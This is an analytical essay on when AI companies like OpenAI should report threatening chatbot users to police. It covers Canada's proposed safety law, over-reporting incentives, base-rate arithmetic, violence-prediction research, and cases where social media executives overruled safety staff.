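A company that broke the new law could face an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The most serious offences would carry larger fines, but nobody could go to prison. The lawyer Barry Sookman explains in *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026) that the bill also would not give victims a general right to sue. However, DLA Piper expects the published plans to help people bring class actions when a company's measures prove inadequate.

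None of this is law yet. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in whatever form it likes. Enforcement would take longer. A Conservative MP, citing government estimates, told the House that setting up the regulator and its rules would probably take 12 to 18 months or more (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026).

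### Transparency instead of compulsory reports

Michael Geist, the law professor who found OpenAI's high bar reasonable, had argued for disclosure before the government proposed it. In his Globe and Mail article *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he distinguished between regulating what a chatbot tells people and making a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. He argued that requiring such monitoring would encourage corporate surveillance, and that the reasoning behind it would also apply to text messages and documents in cloud storage.

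Geist would require companies to publish their standards for going to the police and report each year how often they do so. If the standards looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. He thinks a company "should be judged based on its processes" and on whether it followed them, rather than on what a user later did.

That is a fair way to judge a decision made under uncertainty, but an outsider could not do it with the information Geist asks for. Published criteria and an annual total of referrals would not show how often investigators recommended a referral and a manager refused. Under a disclosure law of this kind, Canadians would have known in June 2025 that OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk before referring a user, and would have learned later that it had referred a few dozen people at most. They would not have learned about the argument over this account.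 Parliament could fix much of this by requiring the safety plans to also include the number of recommended referrals that the company turned down.

The current bill also has gaps in transparency. Geist's testimony of 1 December, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), supported a legal duty on platforms to act responsibly but counted 50 key decisions that the bill defers, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that doesn't exist yet.

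Diab objects to a reporting duty on more practical grounds. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but he argues that AI companies have less to go on than either because they see only fragments of text. If they faced penalties for not reporting, they would report anything ambiguous and leave the police to assess it.

He is right that companies lack context, but that doesn't mean they should keep the decision. A company that knows too little to confirm a threat also knows too little to rule it out, which is a reason to give its fragments of information to someone who can check them against other records. This becomes a problem if every company hands over too many.

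### When penalties produce too many reports

Banks watch for money laundering and report suspicious transactions, and governments fine them if they miss real cases. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that raising the fine can leave the government with worse information, because banks start reporting transactions they barely suspect.

The same logic applies to threats. Suppose a report costs an AI company $100 in staff time and lost goodwill, and the company pays a penalty whenever a user it didn't report attacks someone. If the penalty is $10,000, the company saves money by reporting anyone whose chance of attacking is above 1 in 100. If the penalty is $1 million, that threshold falls to 1 in 10,000.

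Now suppose it has flagged 100 users who each have a 1 in 20 chance of attacking and 10,000 who each have a 1 in 2,000 chance. Each group will produce five attackers on average. The police have time to investigate 200 people.

With the smaller penalty, the company reports only the first 100 users, and the police investigate them all and reach five attackers. With a penalty a hundred times as large, the company reports all 10,100. The police can investigate only 200 of them. If the reports look alike, the police have to choose at random, and they will reach an average of 0.2 attackers, about 96% fewer than with the smaller penalty.

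Heavy penalties also weaken the incentive to investigate. A company that will report everyone gains nothing by paying skilled people to read the chats closely, since their conclusions wouldn't change what it does. But a penalty can also be too small. At $1,000, the company would report only people with more than a 1 in 10 chance of attacking, and nobody in this example is that likely to attack. The best penalty is somewhere in between.

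Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000. Even with the $1 million penalty, the company would then report only users with a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking, which are the original 100. The fee makes the company take account of the police time it uses, though charging a company for warning the police may seem perverse. The fee could also reflect some of the harm a mistaken report does to a user.

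The model depends heavily on the assumption that police cannot tell good reports from bad ones. That may be reasonable for bank transfers, where much of the suspicion comes from what the bank knows about its customer, but a report about a chatbot user can include the conversation. If a trained assessor needed ten minutes for each of the 10,100 reports, sorting them would take about 1,700 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. That is affordable, and an assessor with access to police records might sort them better than the company could. The damage to privacy would remain, because a public agency would hold the private conversations of about 10,090 people who were never going to attack anyone.

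Some evidence also counts against the model. British reporting officers can go to prison for staying silent, but evaluators have still complained of too few reports. Penalties may matter less than the likelihood of being caught.

OpenAI's behaviour fits the model, but it fits other explanations too. Its referrals have risen steeply, and forty-one lawsuits over one unreported user are a heavy penalty for not reporting, so it may now be reporting people it barely suspects. It might instead have corrected a threshold that was too high. If lawsuits do lead to over-reporting, rejecting a reporting statute wouldn't avoid the crying-wolf problem, because if courts recognise a broad duty in tort, damages could still push companies to over-report, with no regulator to adjust the penalty.

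Several writers have suggested putting a specialist agency between the companies and the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence centre, which decides what to pass on. Van Dort proposes a similar tipline for threats, with experts deciding which reports should reach the police. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the agency would still depend on companies scanning millions of private conversations. OpenAI already scans them, so a tipline would mainly change who sees its results.

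Van Dort would require companies to send the agency any content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat. Most of those reports would probably be about novels, news or users in a bad mood. If companies had to report only when a trained reviewer found a serious threat, the agency would get far fewer but better reports, and no executive could stop them. Like an internal referral officer, the agency would also need access to the flags that reviewers had dismissed.

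## Are staff recommendations accurate enough to be binding?

If no executive can stop a reviewer's report, the reviewer's mistakes also go to the police. The number of mistakes depends partly on the reviewers' skill, but also on how rare attackers are among the people they assess, which matters more than most people expect.

Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will attack someone. Reviewers catch four of those five and wrongly select only 1% of the other accounts, which would be an impressive performance.

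| | Future attackers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to police | 4 | about 100 | about 104 |
| Not referred | 1 | about 9,895 | about 9,896 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The reviewers refer about 104 people, of whom four are attackers, or just under 4%. The error rate is tiny, but it applies to nearly 10,000 harmless people, and there are only five attackers to catch. Statisticians call the share of attackers in the whole group the base rate, and when it is this low, even good reviewers mostly refer harmless people. Catching all five attackers would barely raise the share of attackers among those referred, while halving the errors on harmless users would raise it to about 7%.

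Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. These reviewers make the right call on 99% of the accounts, but a manager who refused every referral would be right about 99.95% of the accounts while missing every attacker.

### When a referral is worth making

Whether a 4% chance of an attack is enough reason to send police to someone's door depends on the visit's drawbacks and what it might prevent.

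Let p be the chance that the user will attack, and c the harm of a mistaken referral. Let L be the harm of the attack, and e the chance that police would prevent it if the company told them. With probability 1−p the user is harmless, so the expected harm of referring is (1−p)c. With probability p the user is an attacker, and the referral then has a chance e of avoiding L, so the expected benefit is peL. The referral is worth making when the benefit exceeds the harm, which rearranges to:

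p/(1−p) > c/(eL)

Suppose a mistaken referral counts as one unit of harm and an attack as 1,000. If police would prevent one attack in ten (e = 0.1), the company should refer anyone whose odds of attacking are above 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. If police would prevent only one in a hundred (e = 0.01), the threshold rises to odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9% chance.

The hypothetical reviewers' 4% falls between the two. An investigator and a manager could read the same chats, agree closely on the danger, and still disagree about calling the police because the investigator expects the police to achieve more. For these 104 referrals as a group, the break-even point is a 2.5% chance of prevention.

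The Next Web (2026) reports that the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police about a user in June 2025 saw signs of an imminent risk, and that leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". If that is right, part of the disagreement may have been about where to set the threshold for calling the police, rather than how dangerous the user seemed.

Investigators are better placed than executives to estimate p. They have no special insight into e unless they follow up on what police do, and the weights on c and L are moral judgements. So it makes more sense to bind managers to the investigators' estimate of the danger than to the investigators' view of how much danger justifies a referral. If somebody else sets that threshold beforehand, a manager who wants to reject a referral would have to dispute the estimate.

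If referrals make other users less candid, c in the formula should include some of that harm, which is hard to quantify. The 4% is also an average. Some of the 104 might have a 20% chance of attacking and others well under 1%, so the test should apply to each person separately.

### Whether a veto improves the results

It makes sense for staff recommendations to be binding if staff are accurate enough that a manager's veto would not improve the outcome. This can be true even if staff are not very accurate.

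Suppose managers reject half of the 104 referrals for reasons unrelated to danger, such as which cases look embarrassing. On average, the police would then receive referrals for two attackers and 50 harmless people, so the share of attackers wouldn't change. A veto improves accuracy only if managers can tell which of the referred users are harmless, after people with more time and training have failed to.

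Perhaps some managers can identify mistaken referrals. Suppose they correctly reject 80 of the 100 harmless users but also reject one of the four attackers. Three of the remaining 23 users are attackers, or 13%, which looks much better. If police prevent one attack in ten, the expected loss from the missed referral is 100 units, and the veto saves only 80. If police prevent one in a hundred, the expected loss is 10 units, and the veto is well worthwhile. So even a skilful veto can do more harm than good, and a company can't tell whether it does by counting the mistaken referrals it avoided.

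### What studies of prediction have found

The 80% and 1% in the example are invented, and research on predicting violence suggests they are generous.

*The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) compared 357 patients at a psychiatric emergency department whom clinicians thought might become violent with 357 matched patients who had not raised that concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group were violent, compared with 36% of the second. Although the clinicians had met the patients face to face, their predictions were better than chance only for men.

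Structured tools do somewhat better. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people. Among people the violence tools rated moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to offend violently. The tools flagged about 92% of the people who became violent, but also about 64% of those who did not.

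Those error rates are tolerable in a group where violence is common. Among the 10,000 flagged accounts, they would select nearly 6,400 harmless people to catch four or five attackers, and fewer than one referral in a thousand would be correct. A stricter cut-off would select far fewer people but miss more attackers. Both studies also mostly concern prisoners or patients and ordinary assaults. Planned attacks are much rarer, and a reviewer of chats has no interview or medical file, though the chats may contain admissions that nobody makes to a clinician.

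School threat assessment is a closer comparison, because a team tries to work out whether a student means what they said. *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, 2004) reports on a test of guidelines for these teams in 35 Virginia schools. The teams examined 188 threats and judged about 70% of them to be transient, meaning jokes or outbursts that they could resolve quickly. In follow-up interviews, school principals reported no case in which a student had carried out the threatened violence.

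The record is encouraging but small. With no attacks in 188 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, which is above the 1% threshold in the formula. No one can tell how many of those students would have been violent if the school had done nothing.

A later trial is more useful for deciding how to respond to a threat than for deciding which students are dangerous. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012), in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines*, randomly assigned 40 schools to use the guidelines or wait, and tracked 201 students who had made threats. Students in the schools using the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and roughly a third of the odds of a long suspension. The trial was far too small to measure an effect on shootings. But giving help to a student who was never dangerous does much less harm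 than sending the police to someone who was never dangerous, so a school can reasonably act on weaker evidence than OpenAI can.

### What a mistaken police visit can cost

Most mistaken visits probably end with an unpleasant conversation. A few end in a death.

The Washington Post (2022), in *When a call to the police for help turns deadly*, identified 178 cases from 2019 to 2021 in which American police shot and killed people whom callers had asked them to help. In Canada, CBC News compiled a database, *Deadly Force*, because the government kept no national count. It recorded 461 fatal encounters with police from 2000 to 2017, and about 70% of the people who died had mental health or substance abuse problems. These are reasonable counts of deaths, but neither includes visits that ended safely, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of a visit.

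The formula can at least show when that risk would matter. If an attack that kills eight people counts as 1,000 units, each death counts as 125. If one mistaken visit in 1,000 led to a death, c would rise by only 0.125. If one in 100 did, c would rise by 1.25, and the 1% threshold would rise to about 2.2%. The risk for a typical user is presumably much closer to one in 1,000. For someone in a mental health crisis with a gun in the house, both the risk and the chance that the user is dangerous may be far higher. An average value of c is therefore least reliable for the users reviewers are most worried about.

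### Why referral totals don't show accuracy

OpenAI's referrals rose from a reported 15 to 30 a year to more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but the increase doesn't show whether the company has become better or worse at choosing whom to report.

Suppose the company once made 30 referrals a year, of which three concerned future attackers, and now makes 800, of which 11 do. The share concerning future attackers has fallen from 10% to 1.4%. The company now finds eight more attackers a year, but it also makes 762 more mistaken referrals. Suppose too that a mistaken referral causes one unit of harm and an attack causes 1,000. If police prevent one attack in ten, the extra referrals avoid 800 units of harm and cause 762, so they are just worth making. If police prevent one in a hundred, the extra referrals do far more harm than good. An outsider who saw only the totals of 30 and 800 couldn't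 tell whether the company had found any more attackers.

OpenAI has published little else about the referrals. Rijo notes that it did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many users or conversations it drew them from. Besides the Brazilian farmer's case, the only example it gave of a disrupted plot was a cyberstalking case in Florida. Even if both referrals were right, OpenAI chose these two cases, so they are almost no evidence of whether the other 200 or so were right.

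Outcomes would be more informative, but they are hard to interpret. If police visit a user who then never hurts anyone, the visit may have prevented an attack or frightened a harmless person, and it is hard to tell which afterwards. An arrest is better evidence, though police can arrest people for what they typed without showing that they would have acted on it. Mistaken refusals to refer an account are even harder to find. In the hypothetical, 9,896 accounts go unreferred and one belongs to an attacker, so an auditor who picked 500 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of including that one. The auditor could check whether reviewers reasoned well about the sampled cases, but couldn't tell from a sample that size how many attackers the reviewers had missed.

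OpenAI's Community Safety Report could supply some of this. The company has promised anonymised examples and unspecified "relevant data", according to Rijo. The examples can show readers how threats look in practice, but they cannot give an error rate, because OpenAI chooses them. The first edition, due in early 2027, will also come too soon to reveal some mistakes. The Tumbler Ridge shooter attacked eight months after OpenAI declined to refer them. With the same delay, a user OpenAI declined to refer in July 2026 would attack in March 2027, and one it declined to refer in December would attack in August.

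It would help more to know how many recommendations management turned down and what police found in each case they followed up. OpenAI could also give the same old chats to two teams who don't know the outcomes. If the teams often disagreed, at least one would be making many mistakes, and the company would learn that without waiting for an attack.

### Would a referral in June 2025 have mattered?

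The future Tumbler Ridge shooter was already "a known name to local officers" when OpenAI's reviewers debated her account, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. Police had last gone to her home in spring 2025 over mental health problems that included self-harm.

Her chats with ChatGPT were about shooting other people, which would have given police a new reason for concern. Police already had several warnings, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that one more would have changed little, but the calls to the home appear to have been mainly about the danger she posed to herself.

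The chats and the police file together could have mattered more than either alone. Suppose the chats alone suggested a 1% chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a police file showing mental health crises and seized guns is ten times as common among future attackers as among other flagged users. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. A company that referred only users it thought had at least a 9% chance of attacking would not have sent this case to the police, who could have combined the two clues and reached that figure.

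A police records check is also much less harmful to the user than a visit. If officers reliably checked their records before deciding whether to visit, c would be smaller and companies could refer people on weaker evidence. But officers may act too quickly to check first, as with the Tennessee schoolgirl.

If police had visited her, they might have taken her to hospital again. CKOM explains that a hospital in British Columbia can detain a patient for as long as its staff keep renewing the certificate that authorises the detention. Holding her until the following February would have required many renewals, so a hospital stay would have helped mainly if the treatment worked.

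Removing the guns looks more promising, though accounts of an earlier seizure conflict. Officials said police had seized guns from the home "a couple of years ago" and returned them after a successful court petition (Global News, 2026). But British Columbia's chief provincial judge found no formal written application from the shooter's mother at the two local registries, and no adult records of seized firearms relating to the shooter, according to CFJC Today's *Guns in photo posted by Tumbler Ridge shooter’s mother were legal* (2026). Someone else may have applied, and because the shooter turned 18 only in August 2025, any earlier record about her could be in a youth file.

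A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns were returned roughly a month before the attack. If so, police still had them in June 2025, and prosecutors could have used the chats to oppose returning them. If the guns had already been returned by then, police would have needed grounds to seize them again.

Courts don't always side with the police in these cases. Law360 Canada's *Section 117.05 firearms hearing* describes Dupree, who had passive suicidal thoughts and had stopped taking her medication. Police seized her guns after her doctor called, but the court found no basis for keeping them. Dupree had no criminal record, and her husband testified that she was no threat to herself or the family. Chats about attacking a shopping mall would have given a judge much stronger evidence, especially since the test is whether legitimate concerns exist on a balance of probabilities.

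It is also unclear whether the returned guns were the ones she used. Three days after the attack, a senior RCMP officer said police had never seized the shotgun from the home or the main gun from the school, which was of "unknown origin". In October, the FBI filed a complaint against James Bryant, an American accused of conspiring with her. The complaint quotes chats in which she allegedly planned to use an SKS rifle that police had confiscated and returned, according to CP24's *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). Bryant told officers she stole guns from the family safe and hid them in her room, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). A November court filing alleged that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the attack, according to Global News' *Court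 filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

Her messages are decent evidence of which rifle she meant to use, and the officer spoke very early in the investigation. But prosecutors haven't proved their case against Bryant, and as of October the RCMP had not said publicly which guns she fired. If the officer was right, taking back the returned guns might still have left her with the main weapon, unless police had searched the house and found it.

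According to the complaint, she discussed preparing the attack with Bryant between November 2025 and February 2026, so a visit in June could not have uncovered those messages. In January she allegedly asked whether Bryant would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall. She had asked ChatGPT about a mall the previous May, so she may have intended to carry out an attack before she planned this one.

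A rough estimate of e multiplies the chances of several steps. Suppose there was a 50% chance that police would act on the chats, a 40% chance that they would then remove the guns and keep them away for eight months, and a 50% chance that she would fail to find another weapon. These give 10%. More pessimistic guesses of 20%, 20% and 25% give 1%. The public record rules out neither set of guesses, and they lead to the two thresholds worked out earlier, 1% and 9%.

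Delay would have reduced the chance further. RCMP investigators learned about her two ChatGPT accounts from the FBI on 15 February 2026, five days after the attack, according to CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). A referral in June 2025 might well have gone through the FBI too, and then taken more time to reach a small detachment in northern British Columbia. OpenAI has since promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which should raise e for future cases.

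In February, the RCMP (2026) said it was reviewing all previous police and professional interactions with the shooter. If it publishes the results, they could narrow these estimates by showing whether the guns were in police custody in June 2025 and what officers knew when they visited that spring.

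## Do commercial motives explain overruling? The record at social media companies

Letting managers overrule safety staff helps only if the managers understand the danger better than the staff do. Many critics of AI companies suspect that managers overrule staff to protect revenue or reputation, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make a similar allegation about OpenAI's global affairs team. The emails that could test that allegation are not public. Social media companies have faced the same accusation for longer, and leaks, congressional inquiries and trials have made public many of their internal messages, along with their executives' explanations under oath.

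### How incentives could lead managers to overrule staff

Commercial pressure can affect a decision even if no executive knowingly trades a child's health for revenue. Some of the pressure comes from what a company can measure.

An honest summary of a product test can show an executive that a safeguard reduces use of the product without showing that it prevents harm. In a hypothetical test, a social network gives a safeguard to a million users for two weeks and compares them with a million others. People use the app for 30 minutes a day on average, and the safeguard cuts that by 18 seconds. If users' daily averages have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, chance would typically shift the difference between the groups by only three or four seconds, so the company will see the loss clearly. The safeguard also halves the risk of a serious harm that strikes one user in 100,000 each year. Over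 two weeks, the company would expect about 0.4 cases among the users without the safeguard and 0.2 among those with it, so it will probably see none in either group.

The company also doesn't pay for most of the harm. If the safeguard costs $10 million in lost advertising and spares users and their families $50 million of harm, it is worth having. But if the company would bear only 10% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost goodwill, the safeguard saves it $5 million, and a manager who looks only at the accounts will reject it. In general, such a manager will reject a safeguard costing g whenever sH < g, where H is the harm it prevents and s is the company's share of that harm, even if H is much larger than g. In this example, the safeguard saves the company more than it costs once the company's share passes 20%.

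It also matters who takes part in the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 on a Facebook proposal, called Sparing Sharing, to reduce the reach of posts favoured by a small number of hyperactive users. Joel Kaplan, whose public policy department handled relations with governments, objected that this would be unfair to enthusiastic users, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the change but cut its strength by 80%, according to the Journal's sources. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook had learned a lot since 2016. Kaplan's objection may have been sincere, but he also had to stay on good terms with politicians whose supporters might have lost reach. An outsider can't tell how much that influenced him.

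### Telling commercial motives from honest disagreement

An executive who rejects a safety proposal will nearly always have a respectable reason, so the stated reason alone is weak evidence of motive. A message written at the time is better evidence than testimony given years later with lawyers present, especially if it mentions lost usage.

Comparing several decisions is better still. If managers approve safeguards that don't reduce usage and reject equally well-supported ones that do, the lost usage is probably the reason. If they demand proof of harm before restricting a feature but launch features without proof of safety, they are applying an uneven standard, although a strong belief in free expression could produce the same pattern. An executive who honestly doubts the evidence should also change position when it improves.

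Even a message about lost usage can be ambiguous. A safeguard may reduce the time people spend on an app by breaking a compulsive habit or by taking away something they enjoyed, and the usage figure looks the same either way.

### Facebook's ranking formula

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to Congress, regulators and The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Many concerned a 2018 change, when Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. The company said this would show people more posts from friends and family. But people also comment on things that make them furious, and Facebook's researchers warned that the formula was rewarding outrage and misinformation.

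One of several remedies staff proposed would have removed the boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of users would reshare. Facebook had already done this for posts about health and civic matters, and in April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led some of the integrity work, asked Zuckerberg about extending it to other posts. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but that the company wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

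That is fairly strong evidence that an engagement measure limited what safety staff could do, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg was thinking about money. The company had presented MSI as a measure of whether people were getting something worthwhile from Facebook, and he may have believed that. When Haugen told the Senate that the company put profits before people, he replied that it was illogical to accuse Facebook of pushing angry posts for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear next to them. He could also point to early 2018, when he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. In 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's meeting, Facebook began testing less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

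In 2020 Facebook tested a system that demoted posts its software predicted users would call "bad for the world". The New York Times reported that the system worked, but that people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as good except that they "led to a decrease in sessions", and the company adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce sessions. The staff's evidence was not in dispute, and the written reason for weakening the safeguard was the drop in usage.

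The other decision was about the angry-face emoji. Facebook's data scientists had found by 2019 that posts attracting it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020 the company cut the emoji's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall, according to documents described in The Washington Post. As the commercial explanation predicts, staff got their way on a change that turned out not to hurt the business, but got only a diluted version of the one that had a commercial downside. These are only two cases, but they are more persuasive than a former employee's general impression of the company's priorities.

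### The cosmetic-surgery filters

Who overruled whom is clearer in the dispute over Instagram's filters, but the motive is harder to identify. The filters altered users' faces in photos and videos. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, paused those that mimicked plastic surgery after outsiders warned about harm to young girls, as Zuckerberg testified in a trial covered by the Daily Journal. The pause covered effects that makeup couldn't achieve, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*.

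Documents from 2019 showed executives urging Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, not to lift the ban, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Defends Instagram Age Checks at Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*. Quartz reported that one executive who wanted a ban warned of body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance. State complaints filed in 2023 quote Margaret Gould Stewart, a senior design executive, telling Zuckerberg that she would support his decision but didn't think it was right given the risks.

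Accounts differ on who the experts were. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported that the company had hired experts who affirmed that the filters contributed to girls' body-image problems. EPPC's *Under oath, Meta’s Zuckerberg showed why Big Tech can’t police itself*, an opinion piece, describes 18 "internal experts". If the experts were consultants, Zuckerberg was rejecting outside advice rather than overruling staff when he disagreed with them. But the messages from his own executives are enough to make this a case of overruling.

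Zuckerberg and Mosseri allowed the filters back. Zuckerberg testified that Instagram let people use them but didn't recommend them, and that Meta never made any of its own. He had called removing them "paternalistic". Fortune (2026) reports that he said in a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury that he cared about letting people express themselves, and that the "anecdotal examples" he had heard weren't convincing evidence of harm. He said of the internal dispute that "it's not surprising that people disagreed".

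His compromise counts somewhat against a purely commercial explanation, because a company trying to maximize use of the filters would have recommended them. He also testified that teenagers account for less than 1% of Meta's revenue. At the same trial in Los Angeles, Mosseri said that profiting from decisions that harm people's well-being is bad for the company in the long run (Fortune, 2026).

But other evidence makes the commercial explanation hard to dismiss. The states' complaints quote Zuckerberg as writing in April 2020 that there was a "clear demand" for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. He may have meant that users wanted the filters to express themselves, but demand also matters commercially. Teenagers are also worth more to a company than the revenue they currently bring in, because they grow into adult users. In court, lawyers showed Zuckerberg an internal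 presentation arguing that to win teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". He replied that the lawyers had misconstrued it and that it might refer to services for children under 13.

His comment about anecdotes is also hard to reconcile with a study Facebook had commissioned from the University of Chicago, which suggested that beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health. It is unclear from the reported testimony whether he saw the findings before he decided. If he did, he could have thought the study was weak, but "no data" would be a poor description of it. Either way, he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict the filters. Paternalism is also a weaker objection to a rule for 13-year-olds than to one for adults, so Meta could have banned the filters for minors alone.

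Meta agreed to ban cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18 in an August 2026 settlement with the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The new rule is closer to the position of the staff who opposed lifting the earlier ban than to Zuckerberg's. That doesn't prove the original warnings were right, because a company may settle to avoid a trial.

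### Coded incitement at Twitter

Anika Collier Navaroli was a senior member of the team that wrote Twitter's safety rules for the United States. On 29 September 2020, in a televised debate, President Donald Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". Her team saw users repeat the phrase and write that they were "locked and loaded". Such posts didn't openly threaten anyone, so the team drafted a policy on coded incitement to violence that would have let moderators remove them.

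Navaroli later told the House committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol that Twitter's leaders had resisted the policy. She said it needed approval from her superiors in trust and safety and the executives above them. One of their objections was that someone who was "locked and loaded" might be talking about defending their home. She testified that she had warned for months that people would die without some intervention, and that on 5 January 2021, the day before the attack, she realised none was coming. Twitter responded that it had taken unprecedented steps to deal with threats around the election.

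The objection about self-defence was reasonable. A moderator reading two or three words has even less context than an OpenAI reviewer reading a long chat, and a rule against coded language could remove many harmless posts. It's also impossible to say whether the policy would have prevented any violence, since rioters also organised on other services. Navaroli said Twitter resisted the policy because it relished being Trump's favourite service and the power this gave it. She was well placed to observe her superiors, but she had lost the argument, and the motive she described was partly a wish for influence rather than revenue.

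Navaroli gave a clearer example of overruling to another House committee in February 2023. In July 2019, Trump had tweeted that several congresswomen should "go back" to the countries they came from. Twitter's abuse policy listed telling immigrants to go back where they came from as an example of a violation. Navaroli testified that her team recommended finding Trump in violation, that the vice president of trust and safety overruled the team, and that Twitter then deleted the example from the policy. Twitter said at the time that the tweets broke no rules.

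Doubts about the evidence are a less likely explanation here, because the policy contained almost the same words as the tweet. If the sequence was as Navaroli described, the company changed the rule to fit the decision. The person who overruled the team ran trust and safety, not advertising or public relations. Giving the head of trust and safety the final say would therefore have changed nothing unless someone independent could have held them to the published rule.

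Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021, and its shares fell by about 6% on the next trading day. Executives could quickly see that cost, but they had no comparable market figure for the violence a ban might prevent.

### The Meta trials of 2026

Juries have now heard much of the evidence about Meta. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for the harm that their deliberately habit-forming products had done to a 20-year-old woman, and awarded her $6 million (Claims Journal, 2026). She had often used the filters, and alleged in her lawsuit that they contributed to body dysmorphia. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including abuse in her family. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that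 found it to blame*, 2026).

In March a New Mexico jury went further, finding that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. It imposed $375 million in penalties. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered safeguards, including a limit of 90 hours a month for minors and restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the measures would apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal. The company said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

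Neither jury had to decide why Zuckerberg rejected his colleagues' advice about the filters, because a company can be liable for a harmful design even if nobody inside it objected. The New Mexico finding is more relevant to motive, since managers who know about a harm and hide it can't easily claim they merely read the evidence differently. But it concerns the company's conduct as a whole and doesn't show that anyone rejected a particular staff recommendation for money.

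A third case came closest to testing the motive. In opening statements in August, more than two dozen states accused Meta of hiding harms and putting profits first, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360, *'Profits Won'*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to decide the claims without a trial because the two sides disputed important facts. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety when designing its products, and that it makes no money from people who step away from them (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). This is sworn evidence from a former insider, but it describes an incentive that every advertising business has and doesn't show how often that incentive decided the outcome.

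WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that the states also accused Mosseri of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, even though very few of them used it. A safeguard that hardly anyone uses barely reduces usage of the app, so a company with commercial motives would find it easy to approve. Meta might also have launched the feature in good faith and been disappointed by how few teenagers used it.

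On 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. WNYC reported that the judge approved the deal within hours. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if rival companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Ortutay and Chan add that the extra money also depends on YouTube and TikTok together paying a matching amount. Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

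The maximum payment to the 47 states and their partners is about $1.7 billion a year, or only 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. But it is large relative to what Meta earns directly from the teenagers it is meant to protect, which is less than $2 billion a year if Zuckerberg's figure is right. In the terms used earlier, the states have raised s, the share of the harm that the company pays for.

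The settlement terms also contain some of the better evidence that commercial costs affect Meta's safety decisions. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day, which falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. If Meta considered only how much Instagram is good for a teenager, it's not obvious why its rivals' behaviour should change the limit. A company worried about losing users to TikTok would want this condition. But the condition also has an innocent explanation, since a strict limit on Instagram does little for teenagers who spend the second hour on TikTok instead.

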